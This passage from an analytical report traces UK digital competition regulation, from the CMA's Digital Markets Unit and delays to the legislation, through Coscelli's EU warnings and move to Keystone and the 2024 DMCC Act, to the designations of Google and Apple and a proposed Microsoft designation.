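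In December 2021 the CMA proposed leaving the problems it was finding in Apple's and Google's mobile systems to the DMU. By June 2022 it was instead consulting on a market investigation into mobile browsers and Apple's restrictions on cloud gaming, as Silicon UK's *CMA Boss Warns UK ‘Falling Behind EU’ On Tech Regulation* reports.

Coscelli had told the Lords committee that the CMA should accept an imperfect remedy if it could finish an investigation long before the new powers arrived. In a 2022 article for the Centre for European Reform, *We must uphold online competition at home*, Meyers calculated that a market investigation could finish by the end of 2023. The new powers took effect in January 2025, so if Meyers was right, the CMA should have chosen plan B by Coscelli's test. But the browser investigation suggests that Meyers's estimate was optimistic. Apple challenged the investigation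 in court, and the CMA did not finish it until March 2025. Coscelli's fear of litigation was therefore better founded than the Motorola judgment implied.

### How the legislation slipped

In April 2021 the government promised to consult on the regime in the first half of that year. It opened the consultation on 20 July and closed it on 1 October, according to Clifford Chance (2022). In February 2022 the digital minister, Chris Philp, told the Lords committee to expect a response within one or two months, but the government didn't publish it until 6 May.

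The *Government response to the consultation on a new pro-competition regime* (2022) kept most of the taskforce's design, including the fines, the tailored rules and the judicial review standard. It dropped the lower standard of proof for blocking mergers by SMS firms because respondents feared that the change would reduce investment in Britain. Coscelli had pressed hard for the lower standard in February, telling MPs about an entrepreneur whose investors kept asking whether Google and Facebook might kill his business. At the same hearing, Camilla de Coverly Veale of the Coalition for a Digital Economy, which represents start-ups, said that half of the investors her group had surveyed would invest significantly less if acquisitions became harder. Many founders and their backers hope to make their money by selling to a bigger company, so a rule that protects start-ups from the platforms may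 also deprive them of a buyer. Ministers gave more weight to the possible loss of buyers than to the protection.

The government used the Queen's Speech on 10 May to announce its bills for the coming session of Parliament, but it promised only a draft version of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumer Bill. The CMA acknowledged the same day that ministers would not introduce the bill itself in the 2022–23 session.

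Philp, the minister responsible for the legislation, had already given the government's reasons to the Communications and Digital Committee. He said that departments were competing for parliamentary time and for a small number of specialist drafters, and that the government had put its Online Safety Bill first. Money, he said, was not the obstacle. He also pointed out that the CMA could open a market investigation while it waited for the law.

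There were reasonable arguments for taking longer. Lord Lipsey said that a joint committee of both Houses had greatly improved the Online Safety Bill by examining it in draft, and asked for the same scrutiny here. Philp agreed that the process had helped and said he would consider the request. The digital regime would give a regulator wide discretion, and according to the government's response, those consulted generally thought parts of it were new and untested. The draft bill would also include broader reforms of competition and consumer law. Freshfields' *Hold the Queen’s virtual horses* suggested that the delay might be an opportunity to think further about how the different parts fitted together.

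This argument would have been stronger if the draft had appeared promptly. When an MP asked for a date, the digital department replied that it would publish the draft "as soon as parliamentary time" allowed, although publishing a draft takes up no debating time (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*). On 21 July, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told the House that what regulators had expected in December "has not yet come to pass" (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Regulation*, 2022).

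### Coscelli's warning about the EU

Britain had begun this work before the European Union. Furman's panel reported in March 2019, well before the European Commission proposed its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes a common set of obligations on the largest platforms.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The taskforce publishes its design | The Commission proposes the DMA |
| February 2022 | Ministers are preparing their response to the consultation | EU institutions are negotiating the final text |
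| May and June 2022 | The government promises a draft bill | The EU is completing the law |
| When firms would have to comply | No date | 2024 |

In February Coscelli told MPs that the priority of the bill was a matter for the government, and a week later he told the Lords that "it is not for us to lobby" on whether it should come before other legislation. But in June, after the Queen's Speech, he complained publicly in the *Financial Times*. Silicon UK quotes him as feeling "frustration" that Britain had started ahead of the EU and was now behind. He said Britain had a chance to set sensible rules of its own, but that without them "in practice we become a rule taker because of the cost of divergence".

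By June, Coscelli's message had changed less than his tone, which was no longer deferential. In February he had told both committees that Britain was behind the EU and that this would limit its choices. Geradin had already used the phrase "rule taker" in evidence that Coscelli read before his own hearing. Coscelli had announced in January that he would leave in July (Dunton, 2022, *CMA chief exec announces plan to step down*), and may have felt freer to speak.

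He reasoned that global companies would spend heavily on meeting the EU's rules. If Britain later asked for something different, they would have to pay again, and Parliament would come under pressure to copy the existing rules. This is plausible for expensive changes to products, but it does not mean that Britain would automatically benefit from the European rules. City A.M.'s *Outgoing CMA chief still has ‘anxiety’ about the path of competition regulator* (2022) reports that Coscelli himself told a podcast shortly before he left that a company such as Meta might meet EU standards without applying them to consumers in Britain. The Privacy Sandbox is also a partial counterexample, because Google offered to extend a British settlement to the rest of the world.

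Coscelli thought the UK had the better design. He told the Lords committee that the DMA put more of the rules into the legislation and made enforcement "almost automatic". The EU did not want 27 countries, some of them very small, each to create a regulator capable of dealing with the platforms, so it chose a central system with more detailed rules. Britain already had Ofcom and the FCA as models for a more flexible system.

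Both of the CMA's critics agreed with Coscelli about the design. Geradin said that Apple and Facebook had very little in common as businesses, so writing separate codes made more sense than regulating them in much the same way. Neil Ross of techUK, a trade association whose members included firms likely to be designated, told MPs that the DMA used blunter measures to select firms, such as a company's size and number of users. But a regulator that tailors its rules must gather evidence and defend its choices for every firm, and Lovdahl Gormsen expected the platforms to fight designation itself.

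Coscelli told the Lords that a law which was "a bit more rigid and actually happens" might turn out to be preferable to a better-designed one that took a long time to arrive. "The jury is still out," he added. This was a considerable concession, since his organisation had led the work on the British scheme. The longer the UK delayed, the more the EU could learn from enforcing its rules, while the advantages of the UK's approach remained theoretical.

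### His departure

In his farewell post on the CMA's blog, *Andrea Coscelli reflects on his time at the CMA*, Coscelli (2022) listed among his highlights savings of £7 billion for consumers in three years, the blocked merger of the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Asda, and the establishment of the DMU "to ensure the ‘rules of the game’ are clear". He did not mention that the unit still had no power to make rules.

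He was more candid in the podcast, where he admitted to "anxiety" about Britain's regulatory position. He praised the CMA's record on mergers but criticised its antitrust work because the cases took so long. He had also objected to relying on existing powers against the platforms partly because they were slow. He told the *Financial Times* that he had underestimated how much work the global merger cases would bring after Brexit.

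Opinions of Coscelli differed sharply. De Coverly Veale said there was "some relief in the ecosystem that he's going", according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s UK Antitrust Cop Steps Down With Job Not Quite Done*. William Kovacic, who had served on the CMA's board, compared him to the most valuable player in a sports league. When critics called the CMA unfriendly to business, Coscelli replied that every intervention has winners and losers, and that some of the losers will complain. He planned to move to the private sector. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's general counsel, took over as interim chief executive. The DMU then had about 70 people, and there was no date for the bill.

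## The 2024 Act, Coscelli's later view and the first designations

The government introduced the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill on 25 April 2023, nine months after Coscelli left the CMA. MPs gave it a second reading on 17 May (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, 2023). It became law on 24 May 2024, the last sitting day before the general election, and the digital powers took effect on 1 January 2025. The Act gives those powers to the CMA as a whole, and the DMU team uses them.

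### What the Act kept and changed

Ministers kept the structure of the taskforce's advice but moved several of its limits.

| | Advice of December 2020 | DMCC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for SMS | Substantial, entrenched market power and a strategic position | The same, looking at least five years ahead |
| Turnover | Guidance only: above £1 billion in the UK, particularly firms above £25 billion worldwide | Legal minimum: above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide |
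| Time to designate | 12 months | Nine months |
| Rules of behaviour | Principles for each firm under three objectives | Conduct requirements under similar objectives, but only of the types listed in the Act |
| PCIs | 12-month investigation, no forced sales | Nine-month investigation, forced sales possible |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide turnover | The same |
| Appeals | Judicial review standard | Judicial review standard, except for fines |
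| Mergers | Report every deal, with a lower standard of proof for blocking one | Report larger deals, with the ordinary standard of proof |

Cullen International's *How does the new UK ex ante regime for big tech compare* (2023) suggested that the turnover condition might leave the UK with fewer regulated firms than the EU. The condition excludes small companies, but a firm meets it by reaching either of the two turnover figures. A large retailer such as Aldi, Ginsburg's example, would therefore still have to rely on the tests of market power and strategic position to avoid regulation. The strategic position test became slightly narrower, because the Act leaves out the taskforce's factor about markets of social or cultural importance. A firm has to meet only one of the four remaining conditions, such as having many other businesses depend on its service.

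The list of permitted conduct requirements restricts the CMA more. The CMA may, for example, require a firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms or forbid it from favouring its own products, but it cannot impose a type of requirement that is not on the list. Only ministers can extend the list, through regulations. The list partly answers Ginsburg's complaint about vague objectives, although "fair and reasonable" is still imprecise. *Digital Overload*, a critique of the bill by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argued that the CMA would still have significant discretion to direct the development of digital markets.

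Some overlap between the powers was deliberate. Paul Scully, then a minister for technology, told MPs that a conduct requirement could stop an SMS firm from restricting interoperability between its designated service and other companies' products, and that the CMA could design a PCI if it had evidence of a specific competition problem (Parallel Parliament, *All 12 Paul Scully contributions to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers*). The Act also includes final offer arbitration as a last resort when a firm has broken a requirement on fair payment terms.

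The taskforce had said that the DMU could exempt conduct that brought enough benefits, and the Act sets out the conditions. Suppose Apple was required to open an iPhone feature to rival apps but kept it restricted, arguing that this protected users' privacy. The CMA would have to close the case if Apple showed that the restriction benefited users, that the benefit outweighed the harm to competition, and that Apple could not achieve it any other way. The restriction would also have to be proportionate and leave effective competition in place.

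ICLE objected that the bill gave too little weight to consumer benefits. Ministers later amended it so that the CMA must consider the likely benefits to consumers before it imposes a requirement. But a firm can claim the exemption only once the CMA is investigating it for a breach. A firm that thinks a rule would stop something useful has to persuade the CMA during the consultation, or break the rule and argue for the exemption during the investigation.

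The Act went further than the taskforce on PCIs by allowing forced sales, which the taskforce had wanted to leave to market investigations. In 2022 Coscelli had urged personal liability for senior managers, but the Act does not generally make managers liable for their firm's breach of a conduct requirement. It does require an SMS firm to nominate an officer responsible for compliance, and it lets the CMA fine individuals who ignore its demands for information and ask a court to disqualify a company's directors.

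The technology companies won one concession on appeals, the right to have the Competition Appeal Tribunal reconsider fines on their merits. The tribunal reviews designations, conduct requirements and PCIs, including any order to share data, only for lawfulness and rationality. These decisions also stay in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends them, so Ginsburg's objection to immediate effect applies as strongly to the Act as it did to the proposal.

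An SMS firm must tell the CMA before it buys a significant stake in a company with a UK connection for £25 million or more, then wait five working days, which gives the CMA time to order the firms to keep their businesses separate while it investigates. Parliament also closed a gap that the taskforce had found in the general merger rules. The CMA can now review a deal if one party has at least a third of the UK supply of some product and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK. The two companies no longer need to sell the same thing, and the target needs no revenue. So the CMA will see more of the deals that worried Coscelli, but it must still show that harm is more likely than not before blocking one.

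### Coscelli at Keystone

On 3 January 2023, Coscelli became a partner and co-head of the European practice at Keystone, an American consultancy that advises large technology companies, governments and law firms. He first needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vets the jobs that former ministers and officials take, because he was moving from the regulator to a firm whose clients it regulated. ACOBA's letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2022), set out its terms and named Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Uber and Pfizer among the companies for which Keystone had worked.

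ACOBA thought it unlikely that Keystone was rewarding Coscelli for decisions he made at the CMA. It was more concerned about what he knew and whom he could influence. The CMA had already taken him off its most sensitive digital and pharmaceutical cases on 24 June 2022, and ACOBA made him wait six months from that date. For two years after he left office, he could not lobby the government for Keystone or its clients, deal with the CMA on their behalf, or advise them on anything the CMA had been considering in his time. Coscelli told the committee that he chose Keystone partly because it had no presence in Europe, which limited the scope for conflict.

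The two years ended in July 2024, five months before the new powers took effect. Global Competition Review now lists Coscelli as a senior partner at Keystone and its head of Europe, who advises companies and government bodies with a focus on the digital economy. His colleague Chissell, a former CMA director, advises clients on complying with the DMCC Act in areas including app stores, browsers, search and AI. Keystone therefore has a commercial interest in the regime that Coscelli helped to design. A list of the firm's past clients does not show that he has advised any of them, or which side of the argument future clients would take.

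His fullest comments on the bill date from early 2023, shortly before its publication, in an interview with Euractiv that CEPA, an American think tank, republished. It introduced him as the CMA's former chief executive and did not mention Keystone. Coscelli still preferred the British approach because the regulator could change its rules "as technologies and our understanding of the issues change". But he was more specific than before about how it could fail:

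- The new system might start "feeling too much like the competition cases" and take too long.
- The EU's rules were more rigid and harder to update, but they had the advantage of quick and effective implementation.

He called the whole effort "a bit of an experiment" and said that implementation would be key. This was more cautious than his 2020 statement that the case for regulation had clearly been made, but it was consistent with what he told the Lords in 2022. He was surer about the consumer law in the bill. He said platforms had given the CMA's investigations into fake reviews less priority because it had been unable to fine companies for breaking consumer law.

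Coscelli has made few public comments since then, and those on record do not assess the 2025 designations or competition in AI. Keystone published an unsigned post, *Laying the foundations for competition in AI*, in September 2023, but it gives the firm's view, not necessarily his. Keystone praised the CMA's first report on foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots, but criticised it for stopping at principles nobody would dispute. It wanted the CMA to say what it would do if user feedback made a popular model better and therefore more popular still, and suggested giving rivals access to data, as with Google's click and query data. The problem and remedy are much the same as in the 2020 advertising study.

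### The growth agenda and the change of chair

The CMA received its powers just as the government was asking it to intervene less. Labour had won the 2024 election promising faster economic growth, and that December ministers wrote to regulators asking each for ideas to promote it. According to *United Kingdom* (Eben and Reader, 2025), the CMA's reply largely repeated its draft annual plan, ministers reportedly found it "particularly disappointing", and about a week later they forced out the chairman, Marcus Bokkerink.

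On 21 January 2025 the government appointed Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's businesses in China and the UK, as interim chair. Its announcement was headlined *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025). According to the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*, government sources said they wanted to send a signal about growth while ministers were trying to attract investors in Davos. Gurr became permanent chair on 27 February 2026 for a five-year term (*Doug Gurr confirmed as the new Chair of the CMA* (2026)).

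Coscelli discussed the episode on 22 April 2025 in *The CMA Adopts a Growth Agenda*, a Rethinking Antitrust podcast that introduced him as the CMA's former chief executive. By then he was at Keystone, which had worked for Amazon. Eben and Reader report his view that removing a chair who came from business and understood growth did not look like the smartest move "from a PR point of view", although ministers meant the choice of an Amazon executive to send the opposite message. He also recalled that Labour, while in opposition, had generally supported the CMA.

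Coscelli said that early in his tenure, senior Conservative ministers had clearly told the CMA to become "more interventionist" to help the average consumer, which he attributed to how they understood the Brexit vote. He also acknowledged that businesses, particularly large investors, had complained that the CMA was a reason not to invest in Britain. If he is right, politicians later punished the CMA for activism they had asked for. His account is not neutral, because it makes the ministers of the day partly responsible for the CMA's reputation, but Furman's panel had also asked for tougher scrutiny of digital mergers.

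Eben and Reader doubt that the CMA deserved its reputation. They cite an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found that a few famous cases had shaped opinion of the CMA more than its overall record had. They also argue that the CMA was already working on many of its business-friendly reforms before Bokkerink left, and that his removal changed its message more than its direction. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, however, told private equity executives in September 2025 that removing Bokkerink had brought about a "massive step-change".

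The pressure extended to the digital regime. On 15 May 2025 the government published a strategic steer, a formal statement of its expectations. *The UK's growth mission* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, says the steer covered the CMA's new powers under the DMCC Act and told the CMA to consider any intervention from a growth perspective. A steer cannot change the legal tests for designation, but the Act gives the CMA discretion over whether to designate a firm or impose a requirement, and ministers can influence how readily it does so. Sarah Cardell, by then the CMA's permanent chief executive, told MPs she saw "no tension" between growth and protecting consumers, according to City AM's *Growth mandate won’t harm consumers, says competition watchdog*.

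### Google and Apple under the regime

The CMA opened its first SMS investigation, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025, a week before Bokkerink's removal. It designated Google in general search on 10 October. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer queries with generated text, but the CMA left out Google's Gemini assistant for the time being. On 22 October it designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms, meaning their operating systems, app stores and browsers.

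Both decisions met the nine-month limit, so the selection of firms did not drag on like a competition case. But designation does not itself change how a firm behaves. The taskforce had expected the DMU to write a firm's code during the designation inquiry, whereas the CMA designated Google first and did not propose its first conduct requirements until 28 January 2026, a year after it had started. There were four:

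| Proposal | What Google would have to do |
|---|---|
| Publishers | Let them keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and attribute what it uses |
| Fair ranking | Show that it ranks results fairly, and deal properly with complaints |
| Choice screens | Offer people a choice of search engine on Android devices and in Chrome |
| Data portability | Let people transfer their search histories to other services |

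In 2026 the CMA imposed conduct requirements on Google, including one that lets publishers control how its AI search features use their content without limiting how they appear in ordinary search results. Until then, a newspaper that objected to AI Overviews had to limit its appearance in ordinary results too, and few could risk that because most of the country searches with Google.

A right to withdraw is less useful to one publisher acting alone than to all publishers acting together. If one newspaper withholds its reporting, Google can still write a summary from other publishers' articles, and the newspaper loses any readers who would have clicked through from the summary. The requirement may strengthen publishers in negotiations, but it does not oblige Google to pay them. It is also too recent for traffic or revenue figures to show much.

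The January proposals were more modest than Coscelli's plans of 2020. Choice screens address Google's hold on default settings, one of the barriers that the advertising study found. But Bing has failed to keep people who start with it on desktop computers, which suggests that a choice screen alone will move few people away from Google. None of the four measures would make Google share its click and query data with rival search engines, which was Coscelli's main example of an order aimed at the source of a firm's power.

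For the app stores, the CMA accepted commitments from Apple and Google, a weaker measure than a conduct requirement. The companies' commitments, announced in February 2026, were to review and rank apps fairly, to protect the data that developers give them, and, in Apple's case, to consider requests for access to iPhone features. The commitments took less time than formal rules, but the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking them. It would first have to impose a requirement and then prove a breach of it. The commitments also did not change the commission of up to 30% that the stores charge on many sales.

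Critics had expected something much more forceful. *UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, called the bill a huge shift towards more intrusive procedures and urged the government to proceed cautiously. Google said after its designation that many of the ideas under discussion would inhibit innovation in Britain and might slow the launch of new products. The measures so far give these fears little support, but they do not refute them. The powers are as broad as ICLE and CSIS described, and a later CMA could use them differently. Nor has anyone shown how many products, if any, firms have withheld because of the regime.

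The opposite criticism fits the first two years better. Macfarlanes reports that when the Business and Trade Committee examined Gurr's appointment in 2026, its concerns included the CMA's caution in using the DMCC Act. The MPs also raised his past at Amazon, staff cuts, and the CMA's failure to block any mergers in the previous year, the first year without a block since 2017. The committee's chair said that "growth cannot mean greater concentration". One lawyer quoted in Chambers' *CMA and the search for economic growth* called the CMA "a weakened regulator", but added that this remained to be seen.

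It is harder to show that the growth agenda caused the caution. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026) links the steer and the new chair to a less interventionist approach to global mergers, but the CMA made all its designations after the steer and the chair's appointment. A new regulator might also start with simple measures because it expects a challenge in court. The CMA's use of voluntary commitments for app stores does look like the faster and more proportionate style that ministers wanted. Coscelli had expected to designate Facebook along with Google as soon as the powers arrived, but Facebook still had no designation in December 2026.

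### The Microsoft inquiry

The CMA turned instead to Microsoft, which had hardly featured in Coscelli's case for the regime. In July 2025 a CMA market investigation into cloud computing had found that Microsoft's software licensing put rival cloud providers at a disadvantage. The investigation did not impose a remedy itself, but recommended that the CMA use its SMS powers, which let it adapt a remedy over time. Coscelli had argued for this division of labour when he preferred to wait for the new law.

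The CMA opened an inquiry into Microsoft's business software in May 2026, and on 16 October it proposed to designate the company. Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, reports that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products. The case rests partly on how hard it is for them to switch. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA was also examining how Microsoft bundles its software and the position of companies that compete with its AI assistant, Copilot. If an employer already pays for Microsoft's office programs and Copilot works inside them, a rival assistant may struggle to win that customer even if it is better.

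The designation would cover five activities. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists cloud licensing, interoperability, AI features and security software as areas for possible further work. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026) adds that the CMA would look at making it easier for developers to connect their products to Microsoft's. The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to make a final decision, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026), and would then have to consult again before imposing any conduct requirement.
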